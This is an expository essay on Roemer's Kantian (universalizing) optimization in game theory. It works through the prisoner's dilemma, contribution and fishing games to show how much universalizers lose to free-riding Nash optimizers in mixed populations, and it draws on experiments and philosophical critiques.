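# Universalizing agents and free-riders in mixed populations

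## What a universalizing agent does

A universalizing agent picks the action it would want everyone to take. Suppose one meets a defector in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The universalizer considers which choice it would want both players to make. It would get 3 points from joint cooperation and 1 from joint defection, so it cooperates. The defector defects and gets 5 points, while the universalizer gets 0.

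Two universalizers would have earned 3 points each, and two defectors 1 point each. The rule works well when every agent follows it, but in a mixed population, where agents choose by different rules, a free-rider can do better than the universalizers around it. A free-rider is an agent that benefits from the restraint or contributions of others without matching them. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much universalizers lose to free-riders, and whether amending their rule would protect them.

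*Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo, 2026) recounts that Laffont first studied the idea in economics in 1975, in an economy of identical people who can each pay towards a public good. If each person assumes that everyone else will give the same amount as they do, they supply the efficient quantity without a tax to force them. The economist John Roemer later built a general theory on this idea, beginning with *Kantian Equilibrium* (Roemer, 2010), and his term for these agents, "Kantian optimizers", is still used. The term alludes to Immanuel Kant's command to act only on a maxim that one could will to become a universal law, but in this literature "Kantian" describes how agents choose and makes no claim about Kant. Grillo notes that judging an action by what would happen if everyone took it is closer to rule-consequentialism, the view that the right rules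 are those with the best consequences, than to Kant's own ethics.

### Three games

A game is a model of agents whose choices affect one another. *Social interactions*, part of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, specifies a game by listing the players, the actions open to each, the order in which they move, what each knows when moving, and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions. In the three games below, two players move once, at the same time, and both know all the payoffs.

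A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. When every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, the combination is a Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by changing only its own action. In CORE Econ's *Best responses in the rice–cassava game*, two farmers sell in the same market. If one plants cassava and the other plants rice, they avoid flooding the market with a single crop, and neither wants to switch. A Nash optimizer, such as the defector above, always looks for its best response, taking the others' actions as fixed.

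The farmers' equilibrium is good for both of them, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't guarantee this. Economists judge outcomes by a separate standard, Pareto efficiency. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is better for at least one player and worse for none, and an outcome is Pareto efficient if no attainable outcome dominates it. This standard is weak enough that the outcome of 0 and 5 between the universalizer and the defector meets it, since any other outcome would be worse for the defector.

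The prisoner's dilemma has these payoffs, with one's own payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The order of the payoffs creates the dilemma. A lone defector earns 5, joint cooperators earn 3 each, joint defectors earn 1 each, and a lone cooperator earns 0. A player therefore earns more by defecting whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). Two Nash optimizers defect and earn 1 each, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, while two universalizers cooperate and earn 3 each.

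In the contribution game each player chooses how much to give to a common project. Write x₁ for one's own contribution and x₂ for the other player's. One's payoff is

x₁ + x₂ − x₁²/2.

Each unit given is worth 1 to each player, but only the giver bears the cost, which is x²/2 for a contribution of x. Sloev and Lianos (2026) use a more general version of this game to study free-riding in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*. A Nash optimizer raises its contribution until a further small increase would cost it as much as it gains, which happens at 1 whatever the other player does. Two Nash optimizers therefore give 1 each and earn 1 + 1 − ½ = 1.5 each. A universalizer imagines both players giving the same amount x, so it maximizes 2x − x²/2. The maximum is at x = 2, and two universalizers earn 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 each.

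The third game is about a shared lake. Each unit of fish is worth 12 minus the total catch, so one's payoff is

x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂),

where x₁ is now one's own catch. Here the best response depends on the other fisher: if the other takes x₂, it is (12 − x₂)/2. Two Nash optimizers end up taking 4 each, since 4 is the best response to 4, and they earn 4 × 4 = 16 each. A universalizer looks for the largest value of x(12 − 2x) and finds it at 3. Two of them earn 3 × 6 = 18 each. The games also differ in a way that matters once the two kinds of agent meet. A Nash optimizer in the contribution game gives 1 however generous its partner is, but on the lake it fishes more when its partner fishes less.

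| Game | Two Nash optimizers | Two universalizers |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | defect, earn 1 each | cooperate, earn 3 each |
| Contribution game | give 1, earn 1.5 each | give 2, earn 2 each |
| Fishing game | take 4, earn 16 each | take 3, earn 18 each |

### The simple Kantian equilibrium

The universalizers' outcomes in the right-hand column are simple Kantian equilibria. The definition comes from Roemer (2019), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*. Let Vᵢ stand for the payoff of player i. A common action k is a simple Kantian equilibrium if, for every player i and every other action e,

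Vᵢ(k, k, …, k) ≥ Vᵢ(e, e, …, e).

In words, k is the action that each player would most like everyone to take. To find it, a player compares only the outcomes in which all players do the same thing. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves two of the four cells, (3, 3) and (1, 1), and excludes the tempting payoff of 5.

All three games are symmetric, meaning that the players have the same actions and swapping their places swaps their payoffs. The players therefore rank the outcomes in which everyone takes the same action in the same order. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) observe in *Kant-Q* that a simple Kantian equilibrium always exists in such games when the number of actions is finite, because at least one of these outcomes must rank highest.

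If players can randomize, whether a universalizer would choose certain cooperation depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if each player cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which keeps rising until p reaches 1, so a universalizer would still cooperate with certainty. If the lone defector's payoff were 8 instead of 5, a universalizer would want both players to cooperate with probability ¾, for an expected 3.25 each, because one of them would sometimes get the 8. Roemer finds the same thing in his own version of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the condition for certain cooperation to be best, which is that the payoff for joint cooperation must be at least the average of the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs. The original game meets this condition, since 3 is above 2.5.

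### Why the outcome is efficient

Roemer's central result is that the simple Kantian equilibrium is Pareto efficient in every strictly monotone game. A game is strictly monotone increasing if each player's payoff rises whenever another player's action rises, as with contributions. It is strictly monotone decreasing if each player's payoff falls when another player's action rises, as with fishing. The prisoner's dilemma is also strictly monotone decreasing if defection counts as the higher action, because a player is always worse off when the other switches from cooperation to defection.

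The proof is short. Take the decreasing case, let k be the simple Kantian equilibrium, and suppose that some other set of actions (e₁, …, eₙ) Pareto-dominates it. These actions cannot all be equal. If they were, at least one player would prefer that common action to k, and k would not be the equilibrium. So some players act more than others. Let j be a player whose action is the smallest, and cut everybody else down to j's level. Player j has changed nothing and the others now fish less, so j gains:

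Vⱼ(eⱼ, …, eⱼ) > Vⱼ(e₁, …, eₙ) ≥ Vⱼ(k, …, k).

The second step holds because the supposed improvement leaves nobody worse off than at k. But then j would rather have everyone play eⱼ than k, which contradicts the definition of k. No such improvement exists. In the increasing case the argument starts from the largest contributor and raises everyone else to that level. (The fishing game has a small wrinkle, since a fisher who takes nothing does not care what the others take. Such a fisher earns 0, though, which is worse than 18, so no improvement could include one.)

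In all three games the universalizers do better than the theorem guarantees. Their joint payoffs of 6, 4 and 36 are the largest totals any actions can produce, so even side payments between the players could not make both better off. Roemer proves a similar result for a more general fishing economy, in which no way of redistributing the catch could make everyone better off than at the equilibrium.

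The proof compares outcomes but does not show that any player will reach them. Roemer says he has no obvious account of how players would arrive at a Kantian equilibrium, and adds that the theory of Nash equilibrium has the same gap. The universalizers' outcome is also not a Nash equilibrium in any of the three games, so it lasts only as long as both players keep universalizing. The best response to a cooperator is to defect, the best response to a contribution of 2 is to give 1, and the best response to a catch of 3 is to take 4.5.

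### When the players differ

These results depend a good deal on symmetry. Suppose that in the contribution game giving costs the second player half as much, x²/4 instead of x²/2. The first player would then like both to give 2, and the second would like both to give 4. They disagree about which action everyone should take, so the game has no simple Kantian equilibrium.

For such cases Roemer has players universalize a change instead of an action. A fisher who is thinking of fishing 5 per cent longer asks: would I like it if everyone fished 5 per cent longer? If no player wants everyone's action scaled up or down by the same factor, the players are at a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. Formally, a set of actions x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is one if, for every player i and every factor a ≥ 0,

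Vᵢ(x) ≥ Vᵢ(ax).

Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, turn this into a condition that one can solve. At the equilibrium a tiny common rescaling must leave each player's payoff unchanged:

x₁ ∂Vᵢ/∂x₁ + … + xₙ ∂Vᵢ/∂xₙ = 0 for every player i.

In the solution to the lopsided contribution game, the first player gives about 2.41 and the second about 3.41, and each earns about 2.91. As Nash optimizers, they would give 1 and 2 and earn 2.5 and 2, so both gain from universalizing. In the original games, where the players are alike, contributions of 2 and catches of 3 also pass the scaling test.

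Roemer shows that a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium of a strictly monotone game is Pareto efficient if every action in it is positive. The condition is needed because zero times any factor is still zero, so two players who give nothing pass the scaling test even though both would be better off giving 2. Sloev and Lianos exclude this second solution by assuming that two universalizers settle on the efficient one, a convention that the scaling test does not justify.

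Efficiency also does not mean that everybody gains. In an example from Grillo, two people with incomes of 1 and 3 pay towards a public good, and each person's payoff is the total paid in multiplied by the income they keep. In the Nash equilibrium, the poorer person pays nothing and the richer pays 1.5, for payoffs of 1.5 and 2.25. In the multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, both pay half their income, and the payoffs are 1 and 3. The poorer person is worse off than in the Nash equilibrium. That seems a real weakness in a theory of cooperation, and free-riders don't cause it, since everyone in the example universalizes.

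Roemer thinks the simple question, "What would I like everyone to do?", is natural enough that many people ask it. He regards the multiplicative version, the scaling test, as a recommendation that a planner might make to a fishing community that cares about fairness, rather than a description of how people think.

### Selfish preferences

Roemer's universalizer is selfish rather than altruistic. Behavioral economists usually explain cooperation by adding something to people's preferences, such as a taste for fairness or a "warm glow" from doing good, and then let them optimize in Nash's way. Roemer leaves preferences selfish and changes how agents optimize. A Nash optimizer takes the other players' actions as given, while a Kantian optimizer treats the others as taking part in a joint action and asks which joint action would be best for itself.

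Universalizers can be hard to tell from altruists by their behavior. If each player in a symmetric game wanted to maximize the sum of everyone's payoffs, the simple Kantian equilibrium would also be a Nash equilibrium of that altered game. If everyone takes 3 from the lake, they could be universalizers or altruists. When the players differ from one another, the two types behave differently. In the lopsided contribution game, altruists who maximized the joint payoff would give 2 and 4, while universalizers give 2.41 and 3.41.

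The universalizer that cooperated with a defector was maximizing its own score, not making a sacrifice for the defector's sake. It compared only the 3 points for joint cooperation with the 1 point for joint defection, and didn't consider the outcome it got, which was 0 points for cooperating while the other agent defected.

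## Why the reasoning assumes that others reason alike

The universalizer that met a defector was right that 3 points are better than 1. But it could earn the 3 points only if the other player cooperated too, and nothing in its reasoning gave it grounds to expect that. Written out, its argument for cooperating is:

1. Of the outcomes in which we both do the same thing, I like joint cooperation best.
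2. I should act so as to get the best outcome I can.
3. Therefore I should cooperate.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because line 1 compares only two cells of the payoff table and the player could end up in any of the four. The argument also needs the premise that the other player will do whatever I do. Then only two cells are possible, and a selfish player should pick the better one.

A selfish player has a reason to cooperate only if the other player's choice would match its own, whether it cooperates or defects. Knowing only that the other will cooperate is not enough, because the player would then get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it should defect.

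Defenders of universalizing have interpreted "if everyone did as I do" as a prediction about people who reason alike, as an expectation based on trust, or as a moral standard that involves no prediction.

### A prediction

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called the predictive version superrationality. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, quotes the central idea: "If reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer." Two players in identical positions face the same problem. If it has a correct answer and both can find it, they will choose alike, even if they don't know or like each other, so each should consider only the outcomes in which their choices match.

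Roemer has sometimes argued this way himself. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2017), in *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer's theory of cooperation*, quote a passage in which he assumes it is common knowledge that the payoffs are symmetric and that both players have equal powers of reasoning. That is, each player knows these facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Roemer infers that his opponent will choose the same strategy he does.

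Besides being equally good at reasoning, the players must apply the same rule, and in a mixed population some of them don't. A Nash optimizer may be just as clever as a universalizer and still defect, because it applies a different rule to the same payoffs.

Even certainty that the other player reasons the same way may not be a reason to cooperate. The players decide separately, so one player's cooperation doesn't cause the other's. Under causal decision theory, an agent should weigh only the effects of its action, so a player should defect even against an exact copy of itself. Tomasik argues in *Interpreting the Categorical Imperative* that the clearest defense of "but if everyone did that..." comes from non-causal decision theories. Under these theories, an agent can also consider what its choice indicates about the choices of others who think as it does. Superrationality therefore depends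 on a disputed theory of rational choice as well as on the other player reasoning the same way.

### Trust

Roemer's stated position in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism* (2017) is more cautious. He holds that people ask the Kantian question when they are in a situation of solidarity, which he defines, with a dictionary, as "a union of purpose, interests, or sympathies among the members of a group". Solidarity in this sense is a state of the world, not something the members do, and its mathematical form is a symmetric game. A member who takes the action they would like everyone to take must also be able to trust the others to take it.

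Roemer writes that trust "must be built up from past experience". Where people have no such experience, he agrees with the standard theory that "Nash equilibrium is the rational solution of the truly one-shot game", meaning a game played only once. He therefore does not claim that it is rational to universalize with a complete stranger. He thinks people are seldom in that position in real life, because they usually have a history with their partners, or share conventions and a culture with them.

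One could reply that people with a shared past usually have a shared future as well, and cooperate because they fear punishment. Game theorists have shown that Nash optimizers can keep cooperating in a repeated game if they expect to be punished later for defecting. Roemer finds this explanation too complicated. Punishing others is a burden, so somebody must threaten those who fail to punish, and somebody must threaten them in turn. If the players know which round is the last, they will defect in it because nobody can punish them afterward. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Roemer also thinks fear of punishment explains too few cases. Many people recycle when nobody can see whether they do, and people pay more of their taxes than the small fines and low odds of getting caught would explain. He accepts that fear motivates some people. In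 a strike, threats against those who cross the picket line may be necessary to control a fairly small number of Nash optimizers, while most of the workers would have struck anyway.

Trust alone doesn't supply the missing premise, however. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player who trusts the others to cooperate still does best to defect. Trust is enough in some other games, such as the stag hunt that Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre describe. Two hunters earn €10 each if they hunt a stag together. If only one goes after the stag, that hunter gets €1 and the other, who hunts hares, gets €8. If both hunt hares, they get €6 each. A hunter who trusts the other to go for the stag therefore earns more by joining in, €10 instead of €8. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who trusts the other gives up 2 points by cooperating, so something other than trust has to explain the cooperation.

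Roemer offers a moral explanation, proposing that many people have come to believe that the right thing to do is the action they would like everyone to take. His universalizer thus pursues a selfish goal by a moral method, which it uses only if it trusts others.

### A moral standard

Without the requirement of trust, only a standard remains, that one ought to do what one would want everyone to do, whether or not they will do it. If this standard replaces line 2 of the argument, the conclusion follows without any prediction of what others will do. The "should" in the conclusion is then moral, and someone who cares only about their own payoff can reject the premise.

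Istrate writes the rule as a formula. Let x be agent i's own action, y the actions that the others really take, and π the material payoff. The agent ranks its actions by

uᵢ(x, y) = πᵢ(x, x, …, x).

The others' actual actions, y, do not appear on the right-hand side, so nothing the agent learns about them can change its choice. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre point out that such an agent doesn't need to know the other players' payoffs, only that they have the same actions available. The definition of a simple Kantian equilibrium also contains no beliefs about others. The formal theory is therefore closest to the moral standard, although arguments for it often appeal to prediction or trust.

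### When 30 per cent are Nash optimizers

Suppose an agent learns that 30 per cent of the others are Nash optimizers and 70 per cent reason as it does. It will play the prisoner's dilemma once, against one of the others chosen at random.

If the agent relies on prediction, it expects the 70 per cent to match its choice and the 30 per cent to defect regardless. It expects 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points from cooperating and 1 point from defecting, because everyone it might meet would then defect too. So it cooperates, and would keep doing so until Nash optimizers made up more than two thirds of the population.

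In the contribution game the news does change what this agent does. It expects its partner to match its contribution x with probability 0.7 and to give 1 with probability 0.3, so its expected payoff is

x + 0.7x + 0.3 − x²/2,

which is highest at x = 1.7. It gives a little less than the 2 it would have given among its own kind.

An agent that relies on trust expects 70 per cent of the others to cooperate whatever it does. If it chose its best response, it would defect, because defecting yields an expected 3.8 points (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1) and cooperating yields 2.1. Roemer's agent instead cooperates if it considers 70 per cent enough to make trust reasonable. Roemer supposes that people set this threshold at different levels, so someone who needs half of the others to cooperate will cooperate, while someone who needs 80 per cent will not.

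The agent with a moral standard cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and gives 2 in the contribution game. It would do the same if all the others were Nash optimizers, and would then earn 0 in the prisoner's dilemma.

| The agent relies on | Prisoner's dilemma | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | cooperates | gives 1.7 |
| Trust | cooperates if 70% meets its threshold, otherwise defects | gives 2 if 70% meets its threshold, otherwise 1 |
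| A moral standard | cooperates | gives 2 |

### The charge of magical thinking

The social theorist Jon Elster has objected that Kantian optimization looks like a form of magical thinking. Istrate quotes the charge that people act on the belief, or as if they believed, that they have "a causal influence on outcomes that are effectively outside their control". Another critic, Frank, calls it "voodoo causation".

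Elster's charge is fair against anyone who thinks that cooperating will make a stranger cooperate, but superrationality doesn't require that belief. A superrational player claims only that the players' choices will match, as two calculators given the same sum show the same result though neither affects the other. People who universalize as a moral standard needn't believe anything about the others. They do act as if their choice settled everyone's, which is enough for the wider wording of Elster's charge, but acting as if something were true isn't a factual mistake. Istrate doesn't defend the reasoning but takes it as something people do, citing experiments in which people universalize when they judge whether behavior is moral. Those experiments are a good reason to model the reasoning, but they don't answer Elster's charge.

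An experiment by Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre gives some idea of what cooperators believe. Participants chose between a circle and a square. In one version, their earnings depended on the temperature in Istanbul. The circle paid €10 or €1 and the square paid €15 or €6, so the square was better whatever the temperature. All 20 participants chose it. In another version, the payoffs were the same but depended on whether another, anonymous participant chose the circle or the square. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma in which choosing the circle is cooperating. Of the 46 participants in this version, 13 (28 per cent) chose the circle.

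So none of the participants acted as if their choice could affect the weather. A third version of the experiment makes it unlikely that people generally chose the circle because they believed they could influence the other player. The experimenters assured participants that the other player was choosing the circle, so that choice could no longer depend on theirs, whether by magic or by similar reasoning. Choosing the square would earn them €15 instead of €10, yet 49 per cent chose the circle.

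The rise from 28 to 49 per cent suggests that some people want to cooperate but hold back when they can't rely on the other player. That fits Roemer's account of trust, but not a moral standard that ignores what others do. About half the participants took the €15, so for them trust was not enough. But the results count somewhat against his view of one-shot games, since more than a quarter of the participants cooperated with a stranger in a single round without assurance. As Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre concede, he could answer that the game wasn't truly one-shot for those participants.

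The cooperators may not have been universalizers, either. When asked for their reasons, they most often chose the answer that cooperation raises joint earnings. The Kantian answer, that it was the choice they would like everybody to make, came second. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre acknowledge that their simple experiments can't really distinguish Roemer's theory from the theory that people care about efficiency or fairness.

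### Rational or moral?

In 2020 the *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics* held a symposium on Roemer's book *How We Cooperate*. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *New issue EJPE now available* lists papers by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, Itai Sher, Peter Vallentyne and Jean-François Laslier. Much of the debate was about whether universalizing can be rational for a selfish agent or needs some further motive. Vallentyne wrote about the rationality of cooperation, and Laslier asked whether Kantians drive others to extinction. Sher's *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium* (2020) covers the normative side of the theory.

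Roemer (2020), in *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, admits to having been ambiguous about whether Kantian optimization is rational in some situations or is a moral approach. The ambiguity matters in a mixed population. If universalizing is rational because others will reason alike, learning that some people are Nash optimizers weakens the case for it, though this may make no difference if universalizing is a duty.

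Roemer also accepts Braham and van Hees's point that his theory prescribes actions, while Kant's imperative tests maxims. A maxim is a policy that can lead to different actions in different circumstances. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre had shown in 2017 why this distinction matters, using a game with two players. Each player earns €10 if both choose the circle, €6 if both choose the square, and €100 if they choose differently, as when a good meal requires one person to hunt and the other to gather. Players who ask which action everyone should take choose the circle and earn €10. With the maxim "do the opposite of what your opponent does", they could earn €100 each, but they would need some way to settle who does what.

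Hofstadter's own puzzle, the Platonia dilemma, has the same structure. Twenty people may each send in their name for a prize, and a person wins only if nobody else enters. Nobody wins if they all enter or if none of them do. Istrate shows that the best common policy is for each person to enter with probability 1/20. Even then, somebody wins only about 38 per cent of the time.

Shared reasoning can also end in a tie between two actions, so players who both universalize, and know that they do, may still act differently. Istrate describes a game in which two actions are equally good if both players take them, giving each player 5 points. If the players choose different ones, one gets 1 point and the other 2, the worst result in the game for both. Players who toss a coin between the two actions can expect 3.25 points each.

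### Rules, payoffs and beliefs

The assumption that two agents will act alike can fail if they differ in their decision rules, payoffs or beliefs about others.

The universalizer and the defector had the same payoffs but followed different rules. Two people can also both universalize and still act differently, as in Grillo's example of two people with incomes of 1 and 3. The poorer person would most like both to give 0.5. The richer would most like both to give 1.5, which is more than the poorer one has. If each gives the amount they would like both to give, the total is 2. The poorer person imagined a payoff of 0.5 and gets 1, while the richer imagined 4.5 and gets 3, because each was wrong about what the other would give.

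They could agree if they universalized a share of income instead, since each would want both to give half. But then they need a reason to count equal shares, and not equal amounts, as "the same action". Grillo argues that judging two people's behavior to be alike presupposes a measure for comparing it, and proposes comparing how much each person gains from cooperation. Istrate, following Sher, makes the choice explicit with a "variation function", which specifies what each player would do if everyone made the same change. For example, everyone could switch to a given action, multiply their present action by some number, or add some number to it. In a symmetric game, the players can copy one another's actions. If the players differ, they have to agree on the function before the question "What if everyone did the same?" has a definite meaning.

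Players with different payoffs can still agree on what everyone should do. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre change their prisoner's dilemma so that joint cooperation pays one player €1,000 and the other €10. Both players would still want everyone to cooperate, so joint cooperation is still a simple Kantian equilibrium. But they doubt that people would find it as easy to justify as in the original game, and players with such unequal payoffs hardly have the union of interests that Roemer has in mind.

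Beliefs about others matter to agents that rely on prediction or trust. Two universalizers with identical payoffs will act differently in the prisoner's dilemma if one thinks that 30 per cent of the others are Nash optimizers and the other thinks that 80 per cent are. An onlooker may find it hard to tell whether agents differ in their reasoning, beliefs or payoffs. A fisher who takes 4 from the shared lake instead of 3 may be a Nash optimizer, a universalizer who expects everyone else to be a Nash optimizer, or a universalizer for whom each unit of fish is worth 16 minus the total catch, rather than 12 minus it, and who would be happy for everyone to take 4.

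## What free-riders gain and universalizers lose

A universalizer takes 3 from the shared lake because it wants everyone to take 3. If the other fisher is a Nash optimizer, it takes 4.5, the best response to 3. The total catch is 7.5, so each unit of fish is worth 12 − 7.5 = 4.5. The universalizer earns 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 and the Nash optimizer earns 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25.

Two Nash optimizers would have earned 16 each, so the universalizer is worse off than if neither fisher had universalized, and the Nash optimizer is better off. When both are true, the free-rider exploits the universalizer. If the universalizer only earns less than the free-rider, it suffers a relative loss, which is less serious.

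Suppose a universalizer is unconditional, meaning that it keeps to the action it would like everyone to take, whoever it meets. A Nash optimizer then exploits it in all three of the two-player games:

| Game | Universalizer earns | Free-rider earns | Two Nash optimizers would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 5 | 1 each |
| Contribution game | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 each |
| Fishing game | 13.5 | 20.25 | 16 each |

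In the contribution game, the universalizer gives 2 and earns 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, while the Nash optimizer gives 1 and earns 2 + 1 − ½ = 2.5. The universalizer loses because the Nash optimizer gives 1 to everybody. The best reply to a contribution of 1 is to give 1 as well, which earns 1.5, so a universalizer that gives more earns less than 1.5. Sloev and Lianos prove that the payoffs fall in the same order in a family of contribution games, even when the universalizer uses the scaling test and gives somewhat less than 2.

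On the lake, the free-rider also reacts to the universalizer's restraint. The universalizer takes 3 units of fish instead of 4, and the Nash optimizer takes half of the spared unit. Taking 4.5 instead of 4 raises the Nash optimizer's payoff only from 20 to 20.25, but it lowers the universalizer's from 15 to 13.5.

The universalizer's restraint lets the two players together earn more in each game than two Nash optimizers would: 5 instead of 2, 3.5 instead of 3, and 33.75 instead of 32. The free-rider gets all of this increase, plus some of what the universalizer would have earned as a Nash optimizer.

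### The choice of baseline

In ordinary use, "exploitation" is an accusation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines it as taking unfair advantage of someone. The definition above compares only payoffs and does not address whether the outcome is fair. A Nash optimizer in the contribution game may not even know that it has met a universalizer.

Philosophers also recognize exploitation from which both sides gain. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than with no sale but worse off than with a fairly priced one, so whether the seller has harmed the hiker depends on which of these is the baseline.

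The universalizer's loss also depends on the baseline. On the lake, it earns 4.5 less than it would have beside another universalizer, a loss caused by the other fisher's failure to universalize. It also earns 2.5 less than if both fishers had been Nash optimizers. This second loss is a stronger objection to universalizing, because the universalizer would have preferred that nobody followed the rule.

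Roemer used a comparison of this kind in his earlier work on capitalism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the rest of society exploits a group if the group's withdrawal on certain terms would make the group better off and the rest worse off. Roemer also required the rest of society to dominate the group. These games involve no such dominance, since the players have equal positions and differ only in how they choose.

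### Sacrifice and failed coordination

An altruist can end up with the same payoff as an exploited universalizer. In the contribution game, an agent that wants to maximize the joint payoff also gives 2 to a Nash optimizer and earns 1. The altruist got what it wanted, because it gave up 0.5 so that the other could gain 1, but the universalizer hoped to earn 2 for itself. Roemer gives the example of two people who build a house together, each only because they need shelter. If one stopped working and moved in anyway, the other's extra work would not really be a gift.

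On the lake, an altruist wants the total catch to be 6, the amount that maximizes the joint payoff, and doesn't mind who takes it. If the Nash optimizer takes more, the altruist takes less, and the Nash optimizer responds by taking more again. This continues until the altruist has stopped fishing and the Nash optimizer takes 6 and earns 36. A universalizer keeps taking 3 and earning 13.5, so it is much harder to exploit than an altruist.

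Cooperators can also lose out without anyone exploiting them. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a game invented by the mathematician Bob Wolf, in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, they all get $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who held back get nothing. A universalizer holds back, and if somebody else pushes, it loses the $100 it would have had if everyone had pushed. The pusher doesn't profit from the universalizer's restraint, since pushing pays $100 whatever the others do.

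Someone who pushes Wolf's button would want to hold back if they learned that the others were holding back, as in the stag hunt, whereas a defector in the prisoner's dilemma would keep defecting. Hofstadter explains that people defect in the prisoner's dilemma because they hope the other player will cooperate, and push Wolf's button because they fear that someone else will push it.

### Four contributors out of ten

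A universalizer that meets a free-rider in a two-player game has no one else to cooperate with, but in a larger group universalizers benefit from one another's contributions. Suppose ten players each hold 1 unit, which they can keep or pay into a fund. The organizer triples the fund and divides it equally among all ten, so each unit paid in returns 0.3 to every player, including the one who paid. If c players contribute, each of them gains 0.3c − 1 compared with everyone keeping their unit, and each free-rider gains 0.3c.

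| Contributors | Each contributor's net gain | Each free-rider's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2 | – |

If three or fewer agents contribute, the free-riders exploit them, and the contributors end up worse off than if no one had contributed. With four or more, contributors are better off than under general defection, but each still gets 1 less than a free-rider, who kept its unit. Each contributor also still has an incentive to stop, however many others contribute, because it would save 1 and lose only the 0.3 that its own unit returned to it.

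The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, used k for the size of the smallest group that can gain by cooperating while everyone else free-rides. Here k is 4. Schelling observed that such a group may resent the free-riders and still find cooperation profitable, "though more profitable for those who stay out". A selfish universalizer in a group of four or more has no reason to wish that everyone had defected. The payoff gap of 1 still matters if types with higher payoffs tend to multiply at the expense of others.

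### Hofstadter's twenty friends

In 1983 Hofstadter, then a columnist for *Scientific American*, ran a prisoner's dilemma by mail with the magazine's money. He asked twenty friends to choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each friend's choice would apply to his or her game with each of the other nineteen, with the payoffs in the table at the start, in dollars. He told them not to consult anyone, and to try to make as much money as they could rather than to beat the others. If all twenty cooperated they would get $57 each, and if all defected they would get $19 each.

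Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate. Six did, and fourteen defected. Each cooperator got $3 from each of the other five cooperators and nothing from the defectors, for a total of $15. Each defector got $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the other thirteen defectors, for a total of $43. Each cooperator was therefore $4 worse off than if everyone had defected, and each defector was $24 better off.

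Just two more cooperators would have changed the verdict, since eight would have earned $21 each. Hofstadter's letter gave an example in which eleven cooperators would earn $30 each and nine defectors $63 each. Those cooperators would suffer a large loss relative to the defectors, but nobody would have exploited them.

The reasons people gave make this a poor test of universalizing. The philosopher Dan Dennett cooperated because he would rather have $3 from cooperating than $10 from defecting. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Hofstadter was disappointed in these reasons because he had hoped people would cooperate on the grounds that everyone would reason alike.

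Some of the defectors came closer to universalizing. The mathematical puzzle writer Martin Gardner mentioned "the Kantian imperative" as a reason to cooperate, then defected with a sigh. Scott Buresh assumed that the others were thinking the same way he was. He had felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he predicted six or seven cooperators, then defected because it would pay him about three times as much. His prediction was correct, but he had used the idea that people reason alike only to forecast the others' choices, not to make his own.

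The experiment measures how much people lost by cooperating in that group of twenty, whatever their motives. It is weak evidence about how many people universalize, partly because friends of one writer are not a typical sample.

### What sets the size of the loss

How much a universalizer loses depends on whether free-riders react to its restraint, how many others universalize, and what the game pays.

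Free-riders' reactions can matter a great deal. With ten fishers on the lake instead of two, and each unit of fish still worth 12 minus the total catch, ten Nash optimizers take about 1.09 each and earn 1.19. A universalizer takes 0.6, which would earn each fisher 3.6 if everyone did the same. But for every unit of fish that universalizers leave in the lake, one free-rider takes half, two take two thirds between them, and nine take nine tenths. A lone universalizer among nine free-riders earns only 0.68.

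At least eight of the ten agents must universalize for the universalizers to earn more than they would if all ten played Nash. With eight, each universalizer earns 1.44 and each of the two free-riders earns 5.76. If free-riders always took 1.09, regardless of how much fish the others left, two universalizers would be enough.

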